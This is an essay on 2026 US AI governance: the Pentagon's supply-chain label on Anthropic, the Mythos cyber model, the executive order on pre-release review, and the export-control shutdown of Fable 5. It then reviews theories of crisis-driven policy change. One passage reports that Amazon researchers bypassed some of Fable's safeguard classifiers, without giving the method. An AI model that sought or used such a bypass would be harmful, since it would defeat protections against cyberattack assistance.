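Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its four AI contractors, disagreed over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary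 might sabotage military systems.

Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts, which ruled differently. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes her finding of "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism. In Washington, an appeals court declined on 8 April to pause the other designation, although it expected Anthropic to suffer "some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the rulings left Anthropic without access to Pentagon contracts but still able to work for other agencies, and defence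 contractors could use Claude only for non-Pentagon work.

The final rulings did not resolve the disagreement. On 27 August Lin permanently blocked the measures before her. She saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. A month later the Washington court upheld the designation before it, over one judge's dissent, and found "ample support" for the label, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The government won by arguing that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, according to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*.

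Lin did not dispute that argument as it applied to the Pentagon's own purchases. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to bar its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. That distinction determines how much leverage the government has as a customer, because losing every customer that also sells to the Pentagon would hurt a company far more than losing one contract.

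### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their own systems. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* reports that the model exposed tens of thousands of vulnerabilities and prompted the administration's new interest in oversight. Officials from the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the White House and the security agencies began working with Anthropic on a policy. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this work began about ten weeks before the end of June, which was within weeks of the announcement.

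The White House nearly signed an AI executive order in late May and had already invited leading AI executives, but postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The main change was to how long the government could examine a model before other organisations received it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says the May draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30.

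The full text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, measures a model's hacking ability with classified tests and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases a covered model to other "trusted partners".
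3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Taking part is voluntary, and Trump ruled out reading these provisions as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Trump may have had little choice but to make the scheme voluntary. The law forum Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would have blocked a compulsory one at once, because no existing statute plausibly supported it. The essay also notes that the 30 days run until the release to trusted partners, not to the public. Trump set no limit on how long a model could then stay restricted to those partners, and no criteria for choosing them. Large developers might welcome this arrangement, since they would help write the rules that decide who gets the best models first.

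### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June, a week after the order and well before the framework existed. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

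On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

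The administration's case rests on Fable having the same hacking ability as a model too dangerous to sell openly. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public, so officials could reasonably see a small hole in them as a sign of larger ones. David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within weeks.

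Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, instead describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws it uncovered as minor and already known. Thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the American and British governments, had found no method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities. The company later reported that eight models, including some of its own much weaker ones, could write the only working exploit in Amazon's report.

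Anthropic has a stake in its own test results, but the government's later conduct fits them better than it fits Sacks' description. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and it lifted the controls after a fairly modest repair. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more harmless coding requests. Still, the directive got the vulnerability fixed within three weeks, which is roughly what officials said they had wanted from the start.

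Hostility may also have played a part. Hegseth celebrated the directive and wrote that events had proved the Pentagon right to throw Anthropic out "forever". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic, which led some to suspect that the company was being targeted. The evidence doesn't show whether fear or hostility mattered more, and the two could easily have reinforced each other.

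The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a selected group to use Mythos 5. The group had more than 100 members, all US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

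Bove suggests that Anthropic agreed because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have worried about a government that could switch off its main product. This pressure would not work equally well on every developer or at every time.

### Was using a model an export?

Export law let the Commerce Department act quickly. One of its bureaus administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as goods. The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain exports, without first publishing a draft rule for comment. The bureau had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, Just Security explains, but had never used one so broadly.

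Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June, which allowed lawyers to examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the regulation Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by customers from a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Commerce applied it to every foreign national and did not specify the military-intelligence use at issue.

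Commerce also relied on a provision of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had held the consultation and given the public notice that the act requires before the government controls such a technology (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

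Even a properly issued control applies only to exports, and it is doubtful that Anthropic exported anything by answering a foreigner's question. Under the regulations, an export is either sending controlled technology abroad or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". A model's weights would probably qualify as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers while the user sends and receives text. Under the bureau's 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not count as its release, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

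The government has two plausible replies. The first is that access to a model could amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a user can ask it an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would persuade a court, because the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

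Second, the answers themselves might be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers advice on carrying out cyberattacks. But this control would apply only to the dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep dangerous answers from foreign users, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

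Members of the House had apparently seen the gap already, since in January 2026 they passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule might also have helped, because it would have put model weights on the list of controlled items. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, saying it would have "stifled American innovation".

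Emergency-powers law is an even worse fit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block many kinds of transaction after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, and the Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. The existing emergency order on information technology was designed for imports, and it requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

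Rozenshtein called the export-control theory "plausible" on 15 June, before the letter was public, and thought it stronger than the Pentagon's supply-chain case. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, called the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had lost access to the models, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026) and dropped the case after access returned. A future administration could therefore reuse the theory with no ruling against it.

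### From one directive to de facto licensing

The directive also affected companies that had never received a directive of their own. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. It launched them generally in July, after the administration gave what Axios called a "green light". CNBC then reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun to decide which organisations received early access, which developers had previously decided themselves.

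Critics call this de facto licensing, because developers need the government's consent to release a model even though no law requires it. The fullest case is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. He argues that no single step created the system, but that the executive now sets the standards, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets a model. He says the threat of another directive makes the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice, and that a president could secretly favour a political party or a friendly company.

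A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. That accurately describes the order, but when Lutnick lifted the controls, he said Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire. There is less evidence for a lasting system, because it comes from only two companies in one summer, and OpenAI complied with a request rather than an order. Nobody knows what would happen if a developer with good lawyers and no pending share sale refused.

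The administration finished its framework for voluntary review of AI models in early August, roughly on Trump's 60-day schedule, but did not publish it, which makes its approach harder to judge. Kathryn Watson and Olivia Rinaldi reported in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still secret on 10 September. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helped the large companies, which had read the rules, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from left and right asked the administration to publish the framework, but it had still not done so by 13 October. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented developers from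 sharing models with foreign governments.

The review excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to the Japanese outlet クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026). This gap is strange because a check before release matters more for open-weight models than for the ones the government reviews. Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

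Many of the critics want the government to have more power over AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for government power to block dangerous releases days before the letter arrived. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant the power openly, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Transformer calls the current arrangement "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and takes effect only after release.

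Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blames poor preparation. According to the trade site PYMNTS, he said officials had dismissed the risks, hired no experts to deal with them, and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". This supports one part of Richard Ngo's argument for policy work. The government did react suddenly to a system far less capable than superintelligence, and it had few procedures prepared.

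The shutdown also did harm abroad. The policy institute CEPA argues that it hurt the people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. A leading Japanese laboratory soon advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to a commentary in Lawfare. If foreign customers switch to suppliers that Washington cannot reach, each use of the power will make it less effective in the next emergency.

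### The European Union, China and Britain

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and the law takes effect in stages. In July 2025 a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed postponing some of the rules. Those for "high-risk" uses such as hiring would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission also proposed dropping the requirement that companies train their staff in AI. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to the later dates and added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

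The Commission did not propose to postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The delay therefore helped businesses that use AI in sensitive decisions, but left in place the rules most relevant to the dangers that alarmed the US government.

China had a formal pre-release review for AI before the United States had an informal one. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their systems if the service could influence public opinion. The review mainly checks whether a model's answers break Chinese content rules, so a model that is good at hacking could still pass. In October 2025 legislators added AI to the national Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The amendment promises state support for research and computing power, and calls for better ethical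 rules and closer monitoring of risks. But China also retreated from a general AI law, which was in the cabinet's legislative programmes for 2023 and 2024 but not in the one for 2025.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. The government had announced in July 2024 that it would seek binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it did not introduce a bill. The institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch but had no legal power to delay the model. British users lost access to it in June because of a decision in Washington.

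### How well do the patterns hold?

Executive branches acted before legislatures in the American emergency, but not in AI regulation generally. Between April and August, the president or a department took every decisive federal step, while members of Congress sent letters and introduced bills. But the European Parliament and California's legislature had passed AI laws before Mythos was publicly known. Legislatures can act first when they foresee a danger, but a department can respond to a sudden one the same day.

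The Pentagon and the Commerce Department both stretched old powers. Hegseth applied laws about sabotage to a dispute over contract terms, and Lutnick applied a rule about military intelligence to the general public. The June order is a partial exception, because Trump claimed no new power in it and asked companies to volunteer. Even if an old power fits poorly, a short measure that relies on it can achieve its purpose before a judge examines it. The export controls lasted 18 days, while the courts took about six months to reach their main rulings on the supply-chain label. The pattern is less clear in China, which amended a statute, and in the European Union, which spent the period loosening one.

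The White House was more open when it presented AI as an economic race than as a security threat. Its December order called for a public list of state laws, but after Mythos it used a private letter, classified tests and a hidden framework. There is a good reason to classify the tests, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. That reason does not justify hiding which models the framework covers or how officials choose trusted partners. Presenting AI as a security issue makes secrecy easier to justify, but governments still choose how much to keep secret. Britain also moved from "safety" to "security", yet its institute kept publishing research, including a report on AI trends in December 2025.

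Governments' stated positions were a poor guide to their largest decisions. Trump disavowed licensing on 2 June, but his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement ten days later. The Commission ruled out a pause and then proposed one, while Britain promised binding rules and did not introduce them. Stated positions were a better guide to routine policy. For example, the Trump administration spoke of winning the AI race and did act against state regulation. American policy changed because AI had demonstrated an ability to hack computer systems, a danger the government already had agencies, classified procedures and legal powers to deal with. No equivalent of the NSA exists for job losses or a gradual loss of human control, so officials might respond to them much more slowly even if the evidence were just as strong.

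## How can a crisis make large political change possible?

Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied sudden policy reversals like the one that followed Mythos, mostly in American domestic policy. They broadly agree that a crisis rarely changes policy by itself, but disagree about what else is needed and how long the effect lasts.

### Kingdon's three streams

Between 1976 and 1979, the political scientist John Kingdon carried out 247 interviews about health and transport policy with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in Washington. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) asks why governments suddenly take up some ideas and ignore others. Kingdon described three "streams" that run mostly independently of each other:

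- Problems: officials know of far more bad conditions than they can deal with. A statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme can persuade them that one of these is a problem for government to solve.
- Proposals: specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups spend years writing and criticising possible policies. The proposals that survive are workable, affordable and acceptable to most of the specialists.
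- Politics: elections, new appointments, lobbying and the national mood determine what leaders are willing to do.

A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change makes officials receptive. Someone then has to connect a problem, a proposal and a political opportunity before the window closes. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and found that they often start with a solution and then look for a problem to attach it to. For example, supporters of urban public transport presented it first as a solution to congestion, then to pollution and later to fuel shortages.

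A proposal usually has to exist before the crisis, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). The American order of June 2026 fits this account. Mythos had created the problem, government institutes had been testing models since 2023, and security officials wanted to act. Governments would be less prepared for mass unemployment, because specialists disagree about whether to respond with a basic income, shorter working weeks or taxes on automation. The lack of a single alternative is one reason windows close, according to a summary of Kingdon's work by the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners.

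The theory's main weakness is that researchers often identify a window only after a law has passed. They look back and find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment, but almost every law has all three. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone can use them. That is plausible, but it is hard to show that an unused window was ever open. The Commons Library's list of reasons why windows close also includes people thinking the issue isn't going anywhere, which is nearly circular.

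A fair test of the theory would name the signs of a window in advance, record every occasion on which they appeared, and count how many led to a law. Few researchers have been this careful. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most researchers apply Kingdon's ideas superficially, without connecting the concepts to their results. The theory also gives little help to an adviser who plans to wait for a window and needs to recognise it while it is open.

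Attention to an issue also doesn't guarantee a law. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the joining of the streams as putting an issue on the agenda, whereas Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts an idea as successful only when a government formally adopts it. Between those two stages, a proposal can still fail in a committee or a court.

### Which events focus attention?

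Thomas Birkland studied the disasters in Kingdon's problem stream more closely. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls mainly on one place or group. Officials learn of the event at about the same time as the public, which leaves them no time to deal with the problem quietly.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it examined changed which issues dominated their policy area. The effects depended on who was already working on the subject. After earthquakes, a community of seismologists and engineers brought proposals to congressional hearings. Hurricanes often did more damage, but no comparable group worked on them, so Congress mostly discussed relief for victims. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill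 of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

Many AI incidents would not meet Birkland's definition. A developer may know for months that its model behaved dangerously before anyone outside the company finds out, and a fraud campaign can harm people in many countries without causing a visible disaster in any one place. Rules that require companies to report incidents quickly would therefore inform regulators and also make an incident more likely to focus public attention.

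The term "focusing event" can become circular if it simply means an event that focused attention. Birkland avoids this by selecting events on their characteristics and measuring the attention afterwards. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, acknowledge that such events work differently at different times and in different policy areas, which makes the effect of the next one hard to predict. Requiring events to be sudden also excludes much that could go wrong in a slow takeoff, but in 2021 Birkland and three colleagues revised the concept to cover long-lasting crises.

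### Why policy moves in jumps

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed an explanation for why large political changes are rare but do happen. They described how a small circle of agencies, companies and congressional committees can control a policy area for decades, helped by a favourable public image. Such a circle controlled American nuclear power after the Second World War. Critics then changed nuclear power's image from cheap and clean to dangerous, and took their case to courts, state governments and other committees. Each defeat for the industry attracted more opponents, which made further defeats more likely. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern of long stability and abrupt change "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology.

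The pattern is clearest in budgets. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) examined the annual changes in each category of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. Most changes were tiny and a few were enormous. If officials had made small corrections each year in response to many separate pressures, the changes would have formed a bell curve around the average growth of about 4%.

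Federal pensions are an example. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, recount that Social Security covered only 6% of elderly Americans in 1940. Two presidents asked Congress to expand it, commissions recommended reform, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941, but Congress made only two minor adjustments in over a decade. In August 1950, it raised benefits by 77% and greatly widened coverage. Real spending grew by 25% the next year and by 37% the year after.

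Jones and colleagues attribute such jumps to friction. A bill needs a hearing, committee approval, a majority in each house and the president's signature, and opponents can block it at every step. Weak demands for change therefore fail while the problem gets worse. When demand is finally strong enough to pass a bill, the correction is large. They compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates of the earth's crust together until the pressure becomes too great. In 15 datasets with more than 300,000 observations, they found that changes were more abrupt in institutions where it was harder to act.

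Officials' limited attention has a similar effect. Jones and Baumgartner simulated a government that watches five indicators of a problem. They measured the results by kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. Kurtosis was 2.94 when the government weighted all five indicators equally and 5.65 when it gave one of them 80% of the weight. A government that judges AI almost entirely by the unemployment rate would likewise do too little for years and then change policy abruptly. Jones and Baumgartner conclude that outside events can explain a particular jump, but not why jumps are so common, because the effects of many separate events would average out.

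Other countries show the same pattern. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A general empirical law of public budgets*, found it in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found that in each country they studied, institutions where decisions were harder to make changed more abruptly. Dictatorships have been studied less. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found that Brazil's budgets jumped somewhat more before its transition to democracy, perhaps because the regime took in less information. By the same reasoning, China might ignore AI risks for longer and then react harder, but one country's budgets are weak evidence for that.

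The theory's main weakness is that it does not predict when a jump will come or in which direction. A distribution of budget changes shows how common large jumps are, but not when the next one will happen. Workman and Thomas (2024) also describe a recent debate over the best way to measure how punctuated a set of budget changes is.

### A threshold model

Jones and Baumgartner also simulated a government that carries unanswered pressure forward. The government responds only partly to a signal below a threshold, and the remainder adds to the next signal. An opposing signal can cancel this pressure. After a million simulated periods, the results looked much like changes in the real budget, although the real changes were even more extreme.

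Suppose, in a simpler model, that pressure for AI regulation starts at zero and rises by 1 point a month, and the government acts only when the pressure reaches 12. An accident adds 5 points. If it happens in month 2, pressure rises to 7 and the government does nothing. If the same accident happens in month 7, pressure rises to 12 and the government acts at once. The outcomes differ only because of the pressure that had built up beforehand, so studying the accident alone could not explain the difference.

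The accident in month 2 may still matter. If its 5 points last, pressure reaches 12 in month 7 instead of month 12, even without another accident. A second accident in month 4 would raise pressure to 14, compared with 9 if the first had never happened. People would probably credit the resulting law to the second accident and forget the first.

All this assumes that pressure lasts. If 20% of the existing pressure instead disappears each month before the new point arrives, pressure without accidents levels off at 5, where the monthly loss equals the one-point gain. A single accident can then raise it to at most 10. The failed accident of month 2 also adds little later on, since only about half a point of it remains after ten months.

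| Pressure lost each month | Without an accident | With one 5-point accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | Government acts in month 12 | Government acts at once if the accident comes in month 7 or later |
| 10% | Pressure levels off just below 10, and government never acts | Government acts at once if the accident comes in month 12 or later |
| 20% | Pressure levels off just below 5, and government never acts | Never enough, though a second accident within about four months can be |

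If political pressure doesn't fade, an accident only speeds up a change that would have happened anyway. If it fades by 10%, the change never happens without an accident, and if it fades by 20%, one accident of this size isn't enough. Campaigners who keep drawing attention to an issue between accidents may therefore achieve more than those who campaign only after each one.

The model is only an illustration. Nobody can measure political pressure in points, and with freely chosen numbers the model could fit almost any history. The threshold also probably rises as AI companies gain customers and lobbyists, and falls if a well-drafted bill is ready.

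### Why attention fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, gave the best-known account of fading pressure. Anthony Downs, an economist, divided public interest in a problem into five stages:

1. Experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from many of them.
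4. They become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it, and a newer issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets occasional attention, usually more than it had before the cycle began.

Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if it hurt only a minority, if it came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not, or was no longer, exciting. AI in 2026 meets the first two conditions reasonably well, since its incidents have directly harmed few people and more than a billion use it. It does not meet the third, because it is still exciting and new models keep it in the news. If job losses became widespread, AI would no longer meet the first condition either, because most families would have a personal reason to stay interested.

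Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it against 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it averaged 66% higher afterwards. This figure may overstate the effect, because their "1930s" lasted less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve. The finding still supports Downs's claim that the last stage differs from the first.

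Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs did not make clear whether governments act before or after people realise the cost. The timing matters because a legislature that creates an agency during the alarm leaves behind staff, a budget and people who benefit from its work, and these can outlast public interest. If it waits until the costs are clear, it may create nothing. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, was founded in 1970 at the height of the enthusiasm Downs was writing about, and it still exists.

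### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government expands during a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. In this pattern, known as the ratchet effect, officials and beneficiaries defend the new programmes, courts have approved the new powers, and the public has grown used to them.

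Some of the best examples are legal powers. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use in the First World War. President Roosevelt relied on it in March 1933 to close every bank in the country. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lawyers considered as a possible basis for restricting AI models, descends from the 1917 act.

Spending fits Higgs's ratchet less well. US federal spending rose from nearly 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. Much of its later growth came from pensions and health care in peacetime. The main difficulty for Higgs is that nobody can observe how large the government would have become without the crises, so part of the apparent ratchet may be growth that would have happened anyway.

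The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 looks like a small ratchet, because the Commerce Department lifted its controls but kept the option of reimposing them. Five months is too short to call this permanent. The theory also doesn't suggest that governments keep the most useful powers. For example, an agency could keep a secret power to block models but lose the funding for careful tests.

### Fights over what a crisis means

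People can use the same event to argue for opposite policies. In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, an American reactor partly melted but released little radiation. Opponents of nuclear power called it a near-catastrophe, while the industry pointed out that the containment building had worked. Birkland found that after a focusing event, groups often try to expand the issue or contain it.

Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell (2009) wrote that politicians can describe a crisis as an unfortunate accident that needs no large response, a serious threat to existing institutions that people should defend, or proof that those institutions have failed. Politicians then argue over who is to blame and whether policy has to change. The two arguments can have different outcomes, so a minister may resign while the policy survives.

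Anthropic and the White House fought this kind of contest over how serious the gap in Fable's safeguards was. AI incidents are unusually open to such disputes because several parties can share the blame. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, different politicians can demand limits on developers, more AI for defence, or better security at the hospital, and only the limits on developers would slow AI down.

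Chatham House concludes from past crises that four factors determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance: framing, an authority that people accept as legitimate, existing channels for action, and incentives that keep the main actors committed afterwards. Crises speed up the use of existing laws and forums but rarely create them from nothing. This may be why the Commerce Department used export law against Fable even though the law fitted poorly.

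Research on these contests is also prone to hindsight bias. The winning side tends to look as if it framed the crisis better, when it may simply have had more votes. A good test would compare similar crises with the same balance of power but different framing, and such pairs are hard to find.

### Accumulation or habituation?

A slow takeoff could produce dozens of limited AI incidents and no single disaster. Jones and Baumgartner's work suggests that if governments ignored these incidents, pressure would accumulate and eventually lead to a large change. But small responses can relieve the pressure. When Anthropic repaired Fable's safeguards, for example, it removed much of the immediate demand for a law. A long series of such repairs could keep pressure from building up enough to bring about a major reform.

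In Higgs's theory, government powers could accumulate too, because each incident could leave behind a new reporting duty or emergency power, even if the public forgot the incident within weeks. In Kingdon's theory, repeated incidents would open repeated windows for policy change. Most would close unused, but between them specialists could improve their proposals and get officials used to ideas that had once seemed extreme.

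Downs's cycle suggests that people would get used to AI incidents, though their attention would not fall all the way to its original level. Birkland's definition also suggests this, because it requires a focusing event to be rare. A single airliner crash makes national news, but road accidents seldom do, even though they kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year. In the threshold model, suppose the first AI incident adds 5 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Even an endless series of incidents could then add no more than 10 points, so the series alone would never reach 12. An incident of a new kind, or one much larger than the rest, could still regain people's attention.

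Repeated failures could help either side in a dispute over what a crisis means. After the tenth similar failure, it is harder for a company to call the latest one a freak accident, but its supporters can point out that society survived the previous nine.

Problems may accumulate too slowly to prompt government action on AI in time. A government that waits for a large backlog and then overcorrects can still repair a pension system years late, but with AI it might not act until it can no longer restrain development.

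Before any law passes, researchers could count hearings, bills and news reports to look for signs that pressure is accumulating or that people are getting used to incidents. If pressure is accumulating, the quiet months between incidents should become busier. If people are getting used to the incidents, each burst of activity should be smaller than the last for incidents of similar severity.

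## How often do crises lead to large and lasting change?

Most severe crises probably do not lead to large and lasting policy change, although many of the best-known ones did. To estimate how often change follows, researchers have to include crises after which governments did little, and few do. The best counts cover natural disasters, because databases record floods and earthquakes whether or not governments changed any laws afterwards.

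### Studies that count the failures

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest test, covering 85 countries. It compares the disasters each country suffered in 2007–2011 with how much its policy improved between that period and 2011–2015. It measures disasters against each country's own long-term average, since a flood that is exceptional in one country may be routine in another. To measure policy, it uses reports under the Hyogo Framework, a 2005 international agreement on reducing disaster risk, in which governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities.

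The study found almost no relationship between disasters and policy improvement, and what little it found was slightly negative. This was true whether it counted disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses, and it did not depend on national income or a country's initial score. The partial exception was that preparedness, and the priority governments gave to disaster risk, improved somewhat more after costly disasters, though this varied with the period used to calculate the long-term average.

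About three-quarters of the countries reported better policy in the second period, and those with fewer or milder disasters improved at least as much on average as the rest. Someone who looked only at the countries with the worst disasters would have seen many of them improve and might have credited the disasters.

A government's score for general disaster policy can miss a drastic change in one industry. Japan reported no change in its score after the earthquake, tsunami and Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, yet it created a new nuclear regulator in 2012 and ran no reactors for almost two years from September 2013. The study is therefore good evidence that disasters do not reliably improve policy, but weaker evidence against the idea that they occasionally lead to large changes.

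Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, come closer to a base rate, meaning the share of all such events that lead to change. They identified 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020 and asked which had led to a new basic approach to flood policy. They found three:

- After the flood of 1868, which killed 50 people, the national government took over powers from local authorities and set common standards for whole river systems.
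- After the flood of 1987, a new law gave land-use planning priority over engineering works.
- The flood of 2005 strengthened an approach that combines flood defence with environmental protection and better warnings.

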